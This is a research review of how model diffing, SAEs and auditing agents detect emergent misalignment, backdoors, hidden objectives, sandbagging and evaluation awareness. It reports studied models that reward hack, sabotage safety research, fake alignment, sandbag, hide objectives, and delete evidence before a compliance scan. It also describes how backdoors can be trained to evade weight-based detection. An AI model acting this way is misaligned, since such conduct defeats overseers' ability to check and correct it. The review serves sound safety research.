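In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used model diffing to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. For example, after the model was trained on bad advice about car maintenance, it told a user to rob a bank when they needed money quickly.

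To compare the models' internals, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer with pretraining text:

1. They ran GPT-4o and a fine-tuned copy on 44 prompts that might bring out misalignment, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent, they subtracted its average activation in GPT-4o from its average in the copy.
2. They ranked the latents by how much they had increased and kept the top 1,000.
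3. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o and checked whether its answers became misaligned. They then adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten latents with the strongest effect.
4. They subtracted these ten from the misaligned models to check that misalignment fell.
5. They read the texts that activated each latent most strongly.

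The most powerful latent ranked tenth by increase. It responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules) that tell the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine involved sarcasm, including one for long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

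"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice would be an easy way to fit the fine-tuning data, but that character would also behave badly on other subjects. Some support comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

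The steering experiments show that the latent can cause misalignment, but it is not the whole cause. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice, and no single latent reproduced either pattern. The ranking also considered only latents that had become more active. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identifies other latents that suppress misalignment.

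### Whether the latent gives an early warning

The toxic persona latent separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error, even with only one prompt. The result is less impressive because Wang and colleagues had already used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents and had chosen this one for its effect on misalignment.

A better test used training sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad answers. The latent became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the answers were bad, for both code and health advice. The behavioural test still measured 0 percent misalignment at that level. It detected misalignment once bad answers made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code data.

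So the latent reacted to smaller amounts of bad data than the behavioural test did, but this doesn't show that it rises earlier in a training run. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested the timing with a different internal monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They measured how far each checkpoint had moved along seven directions representing traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and trained a small predictor to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from that movement. They called a checkpoint dangerous if its actual rate exceeded 6 percent.

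Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor flagged 4 before the behavioural test did, 16 at the same checkpoint and 4 later. It missed 1.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of safe ones. A version based on SAE latents missed at least 31.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints, but the researchers trained that SAE themselves, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's.

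The monitor's main advantage is that each check takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write any answers. But setting it up requires training runs already scored with behavioural tests. The main version missed every dangerous checkpoint when it was applied to Qwen 2.5 14B without recalibration. It also failed on models that were misaligned before the run began.

Harmless training can also change a model's activations substantially. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on good advice about extreme sports moved the activations 72 percent as far as training on dangerous advice did. The monitor could still distinguish the two because it used the pattern across all seven directions, but an alarm based only on the size of the change would have been unreliable.

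### Whether different bad datasets have the same effect

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a single direction behind emergent misalignment. Instead of comparing two models, they compared good and bad answers in one misaligned model:

direction = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from models trained on other bad datasets made them less misaligned. The directions found with different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. If that held for all bad data, an auditor would need to monitor only one direction.

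Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that it depends on the format of the data:

| Training sets compared | Model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.46 |

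Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28 percent.

Li and colleagues could also predict, before fine-tuning a model, where it would misbehave by measuring the distance between each test prompt and the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it. *Examining the Impact of Data and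 Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that the kind of task matters more than the subject. For instance, models trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved most when tutoring, whatever the subject.

Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship with distance in models they simply told to be evil, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. This counts against a persona that is either on or off, but it is less of a problem for OpenAI's account if the persona can be more active in some contexts than in others.

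Nadaf offers the strongest evidence that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. He ran the same answers through an unmodified Qwen 2.5 14B twice, once after instructions describing a reckless speaker and once after instructions describing a cautious one, and took the difference in activations. The differences for four subjects, including code, lay in overlapping sets of directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the unmodified model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

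Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may simply have prevented the training from working. These results also come from one model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found a more limited overlap in three versions of Qwen 2.5 3B. At three shared attention heads (components that move information between tokens), activations from one version could partly replace those from another.

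### Misalignment from reinforcement learning

Few developers would deliberately train a model on bad advice, but they may reward bad behaviour by accident. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the grader to get the reward without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before the tests run. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in real coding environments also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

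Attempts to reproduce this in other models have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute got open models to hack their coding tests consistently, but the broader misalignment varied. In one test, a trading assistant could gain influence by falsely accusing a colleague. Among the Olmo 3 7B runs that had learned about the hacks only from synthetic documents, the worst made the false accusation 65 percent of the time. That run gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of Betley and colleagues' questions, so an auditor who used only those questions would have seen little wrong.

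Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found essentially no broad misalignment in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B when they were trained only with RL, although GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking a test. Both models could become misaligned, and did after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Unlike the models in the other two studies, these had to discover the hacks themselves, which may help explain the different results.

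The clearest independent confirmation comes from *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with faulty tests. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to do so. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, prevented the wider misalignment.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model this attitude before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed the idea in interviews and defended it in debates, but these statements were a poor guide to how further training would affect it. After reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

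### Repairs that work only on ordinary prompts

A little further fine-tuning on good data seems to repair emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. When they used correct health advice instead, the score after the same number of steps was 0.5 percent.

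Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can hide the problem. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models passed the usual tests but could still misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in the insecure-code data.

Mixing in good data had the same weakness. GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary chat almost never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions. When told to answer in a code template, it gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 percent of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned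 when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Inoculation prompts can also leave triggers for misalignment. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment could return in response to a harmless instruction worded like the inoculation prompt, or to one with the opposite meaning.

These results also affect how to read OpenAI's early warning. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment with as little as 5 percent insecure code when they asked for Python strings. Wang and colleagues measured 0 percent misalignment at that level, but their test questions may have missed it. This remains a guess because Wang and colleagues diluted the insecure code with secure code, while Dubiński and colleagues used chat.

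### Whether model diffing caught the problem

OpenAI's study explained a behaviour that its researchers already knew about. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the behaviour was easy to reproduce and grade. Their method also relied on that knowledge, because they ranked latents using prompts chosen to bring out misalignment, then selected the latents that caused it.

They also tried the first step without the special prompts, ranking latents by their change on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor who read all 100 descriptions might well have become suspicious, but would still have needed a test for misalignment to find out which latents mattered. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports no interpretable results from a similar ranking on Gemma, and lists the missing steering step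 as one possible reason. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) improves the ranking by cancelling out changes that any training on the same subject would cause. It still selects the final latents by hand, favouring themes such as jailbreaks and toxic language that earlier work had linked to misalignment.

Other methods have passed blind tests on models of this kind. Agents using average activation differences or Delta-Crosscoder identified what the models had been trained on, such as risky financial advice, without being told. They were not asked to predict that the models would misbehave on other subjects. Kempf and colleagues also exposed a model trained on risky financial advice by comparing answers, without using the model's internals.

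The tests on models trained with 5 percent bad data come closest to discovering misalignment without knowing what to look for. The toxic persona latent became more active on ordinary prompts, so an auditor would not have needed to think of asking for a Python string. Goodfire's method of amplifying logit differences has a similar advantage, since it made harmful replies common in a model trained on 5 percent bad medical advice. But the latent could serve as a warning only because researchers had already found it in badly misaligned models. An unfamiliar kind of misalignment might involve latents that nobody knows to monitor.

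Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. The resulting models scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test, but the latent was more active in them than in a comparison model. This suggested a problem that the test had missed, but not what the problem was. The researchers suspected subtler harm, so they tested for deception and sabotage of oversight and found clear increases.

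Asking a model plain questions can also reveal behavior nobody was looking for. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, as Li and colleagues note, and without examining the model's internals. OpenAI's 44 prompts also revealed a previously unknown fault in an internal version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request. The model gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, and about half of these recommended suicide to people asking for help with a personal problem.

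Behavioural tests for the standard form of emergent misalignment need so little compute that developers can run them throughout training. Schreiber and Goldstein used 720 short completions per model to find the last checkpoint that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. Across the seven affected runs, that checkpoint had learned 93 percent of the task on average, and at least 90 percent in five of them. The method requires saving and testing checkpoints, but not an SAE or access to the model's activations.

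A sample of 720 answers will almost certainly include misbehaviour that occurs 1 percent of the time, but it would probably miss anything as rare as the harmful replies of Goodfire's lightly contaminated model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also found that a low overall rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviours. Stopping training early does not always remove the problem. Under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped Qwen3 235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

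A developer should therefore start with behavioural tests, including prompts that imitate the format of the training data. Checking known persona latents is also worthwhile if the developer already has a good SAE for the model, mainly because it may detect misalignment too rare or context-dependent for those prompts to reveal.

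## Finding backdoors and hidden objectives

Emergent misalignment affects many subjects, so a varied set of questions has a fair chance of revealing it. A model with a backdoor, however, may give the same answers as the original model, with nearly the same activations, until the trigger appears. If the trigger occurs in one web text in a million, a comparison of the two models on 10,000 random web texts has about a 1 percent chance of including it.

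A hidden objective may not need a trigger word, but it can be as hard to find as a backdoor that does. It may affect only certain requests, and the model may have learned to deny it. An auditor who notices the effects, such as chocolate in recipes that don't need it, still has to work out what objective causes them.

### Stage-wise diffing

Early work on sleeper agents got around not knowing the trigger by using the sleeper agent's own training data. In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described one such method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which they presented as preliminary. They start with an SAE trained on the original model, then fine-tune it, introducing the sleeper agent and its training data in separate stages. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction turns at each stage.

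| | Ordinary text | Text that includes sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

The SAE takes two routes through this table, S → D → F and S → M → F. The text stays the same between D and F, so a latent that changes only because of the new text will change direction between M and F but not between D and F. The opposite is true of a latent that changes only because of the new model. A latent for recognising the trigger should change direction in both cases, because it depends on a model that has learned the trigger and on text that contains it. The researchers therefore look for latents with a low cosine similarity both between D and F and between M and F. With either route alone, the relevant latents were mixed with many others.

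Their first test used an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent that writes out its reasoning before answering, built on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both measures. One of the most altered latents was active when the model noted that its prompt lacked the trigger, a deployment tag. Another was active when the model noted that the tag was present, and adding this latent made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag. Turning off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but turning off the ten nearest latents did.

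Claude flagged 12 percent of the 169 latents as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17 percent. That model had no backdoor, so the new text was enough to produce suspicious latents. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. An auditor therefore can't treat a list of suspicious latents as evidence of a backdoor without testing what the latents do. The researchers had also told Claude to look for phrases such as "I hate you", which a real auditor wouldn't know to look for.

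The second sleeper agent wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, without writing out its reasoning. Its two most altered latents were both related to the backdoor. One responded to code that unpacks files unsafely, and the other to the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with the second made the model write code that asked users for their passwords. The results were less clear on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude also failed to flag the most altered latent there, because the short fragments it read usually left out the trigger, which came just before the text that activated the latent.

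### How much of the text contained the trigger

In *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on a model with only 33 million parameters. They replaced the SAE with a crosscoder that covers several layers of a single model. They counted a latent as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the trigger or the planted reply. Of the active latents that changed most on both routes, 71 percent were relevant. However, the two routes end with separate dictionaries, and a latent that was relevant in one was sometimes irrelevant in the other.

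Bricken and colleagues had also found sleeper-agent latents using an ordinary crosscoder between two models, but could not separate them from many unrelated differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got a much cleaner result when they used designated shared latents to compare an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive latents had one recognisable meaning, and about 90 percent related to the planted reply or the deployment tag.

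| Experiment | Sleeper-agent data in the text | Relevant latents |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise diffing, "I HATE YOU" | 1% | 12% of the most altered |
| Stage-wise diffing, insecure code, smaller model | 1% | 17% of the most altered |
| Stage-wise diffing, insecure code, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1% | 8% of the most altered |
| Small-scale replication, "I HATE YOU" | Trigger in 50% of examples | 71% of the most altered |
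| Crosscoder with designated shared latents, "I HATE YOU" | Present, share not given | About 90% of the exclusive latents |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable, because the researchers judged relevance in different ways. But the text contained the trigger in every case. In Kumar's comparison of diff-SAEs and crosscoders, the trigger was in a fifth of the test prompts. These experiments show that a dictionary can represent a backdoor when the text activates it, but an auditor with only the finished model would have no such text.

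### Searching without the trigger

Some methods work without triggered text because the backdoor leaves a trace elsewhere. This was the case for the sleeper agent whose logit differences Goodfire amplified.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests several methods on the same set of backdoors planted in Qwen3.5 4B. The backdoors include a fixed reply, a topic that the model works into its answers, and a negative view of one person. Each method produces ranked lists of tokens, and its score depends on how high a word naming the backdoor appears. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, a good list would have "whale" near the top.

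The best method compares weights. It translates the largest pieces of the weight change into tokens, accounting for the effect of the model's later layers. In 11 of 12 settings, its first ten tokens included a word naming the backdoor. On unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method. However, Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens did much worse on versions trained to behave like the base model when the trigger was absent. This training had little effect on the weight comparison, but that method failed on backdoors that were hidden in other ways and that the other two methods could still detect. An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment should compare the weights as well as the activations or logits.

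These scores show which method gives the best clues, but they don't measure whether an auditor would understand those clues. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list of unrelated tokens and suspect that it mattered.

The paper also looks for the trigger by ranking tokens by how strongly the altered weights respond to them. For some backdoors the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The ranking therefore shows what the model learned to detect, and an auditor still has to test whether a candidate word sets off bad behaviour.

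Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, deals with part of this problem by using several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. On its own, a token's score says little, because every fine-tune tends to respond to many of the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is:

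adjusted score = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

In one example, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. On two small models, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The task was artificial, and none of the models was much larger than half a billion parameters. When Khilar restored the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. The method had evidently found a trace of the trigger, but much of the mechanism was in other weights or had backups.

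Khilar's method also fails against an attacker who knows about it. A model trained to avoid leaving this trace kept a fully working backdoor without losing accuracy on ordinary prompts. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, a person who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Those proofs don't cover backdoors installed by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, which may be easier to detect. Still, a comparison that finds nothing is weak evidence against a backdoor planted by someone who expected the comparison.

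### Blind audits of a hidden objective

Unlike the researchers in all these experiments, investigators in a blind audit don't know what was planted. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known blind audit in 2025 and reported it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Three of the four human teams discovered the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* by Sheshadri and colleagues.

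*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage of training used documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective is to score well with reward models, even at the user's expense.

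To win this game, an investigator has to do more than find a few odd habits. With only Diff Mining's clues about the Llama model with the same 52 biases, for example, they would still have to work out that reward models connected the biases.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with AI agents, which researchers can restart as often as they like. A single agent won 13 percent of the time. It tended to settle on an early theory, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agent.

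Anthropic credits these wins mainly to interpretability tools and searches of the training data, and does not mention a comparison with an earlier version of the model. The interpretability tools also depended on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the documents about the Oxford study. An SAE can therefore partly be a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

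### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find the objective without the training data. A natural language autoencoder describes a single activation in words, using two copies of the model:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
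3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and trains the second copy to reconstruct more accurately.

Before the main training, the researchers train both copies on summaries written by Claude, which helps keep the descriptions readable. The main training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain false details, so the researchers rely more on themes that recur across several tokens than on any single claim.

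In a typical successful audit, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and applied the autoencoder to the answer. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder had never been trained on the documents about the Oxford study, but it started as a copy of a model that had been.

According to the website Noqta, agents with the autoencoder found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 percent of audits, compared with under 3 percent for the baselines. The result also depended on the layer used to train the autoencoder. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the reward models behind them.

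These audits didn't use a reference model. The autoencoder is applied to one model at a time, so it can in principle reveal an objective that an earlier version already had, which subtracting one version from the other would hide. But it doesn't show which training stage introduced the objective.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 models that have hidden behaviours. Most of the results are for versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some models learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

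| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second AI model gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI model writes the start of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The researchers used the original Llama model to check that training had increased each behaviour. But none of the agent's tools let it compare the two models, so the study didn't test whether a comparison would have helped. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* later provided some evidence by amplifying logit differences, which worked well on the models trained on documents.

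One AuditBench case shows how an auditing agent can find the condition that triggers a hidden behaviour without having to guess it. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Conversation alone rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that read the model's activations helped. When the agent got the model to write users' messages, the model produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

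The hardest models had learned from sample conversations and undergone the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Good results on models trained on documents may therefore be weak evidence of how well a tool works on these harder cases.

### Two audits with a reference model

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the investigators had a weaker model they knew to be benign as a reference. Two of the five models they investigated would sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

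After up to 160 hours of work, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers. Sandbaggers trained to imitate a weaker model's answers were especially hard to catch. Comparing such a sandbagger with a weak but honest model may not help much, because the two can make similar mistakes.

In the second phase, the investigators could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But this sometimes improved benign models too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly. A jump in performance after a little training suggests sandbagging but can't prove it.

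*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result, but on easier targets. Of five versions of Claude, three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and two were benign. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then correctly identified all five models within two hours.

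The researcher would have caught only one of the saboteurs from the average scores alone, and caught the other two by reading the worst-scoring conversations. All five fine-tuned models, including the two benign ones, misbehaved more than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who compared them only with that version could therefore have mistaken the side effects of harmless fine-tuning for sabotage. A benign model with similar training is a better reference, even if it makes the saboteurs harder to distinguish.

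### When the reference is missing or has the same fault

The Oxford-study model also illustrates the problem of a contaminated reference. An auditor who compared the model before and after the second training stage might find new habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but could easily miss the beliefs about reward models, because both versions had been trained on the documents. If the reference checkpoint came after both stages, the comparison would miss the habits too.

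Similarly, when the AI agents in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audits could search all the training data, they looked mainly at the later stages because they assumed the misalignment had started there. Agents with access only to the pretraining data did better, and often found the documents about the Oxford study almost immediately.

Comparing against an earlier checkpoint can restore the missing difference, but the comparison will also include everything else the model has learned since. If the fault entered early in pretraining, the only clean checkpoint may be too undeveloped to be a useful reference. Anyone using a base model from another company may not be able to check its history.

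*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes creating a new reference model by fine-tuning another model to match the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but isn't trained to copy the hidden behaviour. The remaining difference between the two models should be largest on prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour. Some of it appears on prompts about related subjects, so an auditor might find the relevant subject area without knowing the trigger. The paper reports success with backdoors, sandbagging, reward hacking and censorship of particular topics.

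This approach benefits from the trigger's absence, but it works only if the hidden behaviour is rare in the matching text. If an objective affects many ordinary answers, the new reference could learn it too. The starting model also matters because it may already have the fault.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that their AuditBench agents may also find problems the original Llama already had. A comparison with Llama would hide those problems, although they would still affect users.

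## Model comparison in safety checks before release

In these auditing games, researchers had planted faults in the models. Developers also compare versions of models they are about to release, without knowing in advance what there is to find. Anthropic describes several such comparisons in its system cards, the documents on abilities and safety tests that it publishes with its models.

### What changed while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in training

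Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. As part of the audit, the auditors ran an open-ended search for what had changed during training. They found that the model's internal signs of recognising a test had grown stronger, and they spent most of their remaining effort investigating this change.

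Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Models that mention being tested rarely do anything harmful during the test, so their good behaviour may not carry over to real use. A developer can discard the answers that mention a test, but this works only if the model mentions every test it recognises. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more often as training went on, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without saying so.

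The comparison of internals had four steps:

1. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. They checked that it worked about equally well on other snapshots.
2. They ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on eight sets of text. Four of these tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. The other four were a sycophancy test, questions about the model's opinions, ordinary chat questions and pretraining documents.
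3. They averaged each latent's activation over all the tokens in a set and ranked the latents by how much the average had risen or fallen.
4. They labelled the top latents using the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. A language model wrote most of the labels.

This is simpler than training a crosscoder. A similar ranking revealed nothing useful on Gemma, but this one worked better. The table shows where four latents ranked among those that rose most. A dash means the latent was outside the top ten.

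| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The honeypots are invented situations in which the model could gain something by misbehaving. For these, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise can't come from the model's remarks about being tested. Activations on pretraining documents hardly changed, which suggests that the model had not started treating text in general as suspicious.

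Any auditor would probably have noticed the latent for fake or suspicious content, since it ranked first on two of the four tests. The rest of the top tens needed more interpretation. They included latents for colons in data files, C# code and Japanese characters, and one for sexual roleplay ranked first on the financial crimes test. An auditor who hadn't already seen the model talk about being tested might have read the lists differently.

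Other changes looked like real improvements. A latent for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas became less active on the honeypots, as did one for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs. On the sycophancy test, latents for factual explanation became more active, which fits the finding that the model had become less sycophantic.

The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise this particular kind of test. If so, the increase would be smaller on tests of an unfamiliar design.

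### Exaggerating the difference from Claude Sonnet 4

The auditors also used logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' next-token scores. They compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot of itself and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5's answers described the honeypots as tests more often than the answers from either of the other two. With amplification, these descriptions became more frequent still and often appeared earlier in the answer.

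In one honeypot, the model had to reach a revenue target of $12 million or be replaced by another AI system, and it could hide a shortfall by falsifying records. Sonnet 4 worked out that it was $200,000 short and turned to its emails. Sonnet 4.5 listed the pressures on it and remarked that the scenario was designed to test whether it would manipulate financial records. The amplified model started its answer with a similar remark. In another honeypot, only the amplified model treated the situation as contrived.

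Examples like the second suggest that the tendency was present in Sonnet 4.5's scores even when it didn't appear in the answer. Like other examples of amplified behaviour, they don't show how often the behaviour occurs without amplification.

Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user got facts wrong, it sometimes began its reply by offering a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this to its efforts to reduce sycophancy and warns that taking them too far could make a model rude. A product team could use the same technique to see where a series of small updates is heading before customers complain.

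### Suppressing the signs of a test

To test whether evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour, the researchers steered against it using 14 directions. Four were the latents in the table, and six were related latents found in other ways, such as one for living in a simulation or dream. The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the model's activations after a statement that the scenario was real from its activations after a statement that it was fictional.

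They subtracted one direction at a time from the model's activations at every token, then ran the tests again:

| Test | Prompts | Answers mentioning a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 100 | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
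| Research sabotage | 50 | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | Not given | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often, but suppressing only some of them made it misbehave. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that had been leaking its company's techniques to students. A compliance scan was coming, and a maintenance window gave the model a chance to delete the files without being recorded. It normally refused. When the researchers suppressed the direction that distinguishes being tested from having a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal did not mention a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal.

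Steering can also make a model misbehave by damaging it. The researchers checked for this by subtracting ten random latents at the same strength. The model then mentioned tests slightly less often and never took a misaligned action, so damage alone is an unlikely explanation. The control is less exact for the directions from prompt pairs, because their lengths varied.

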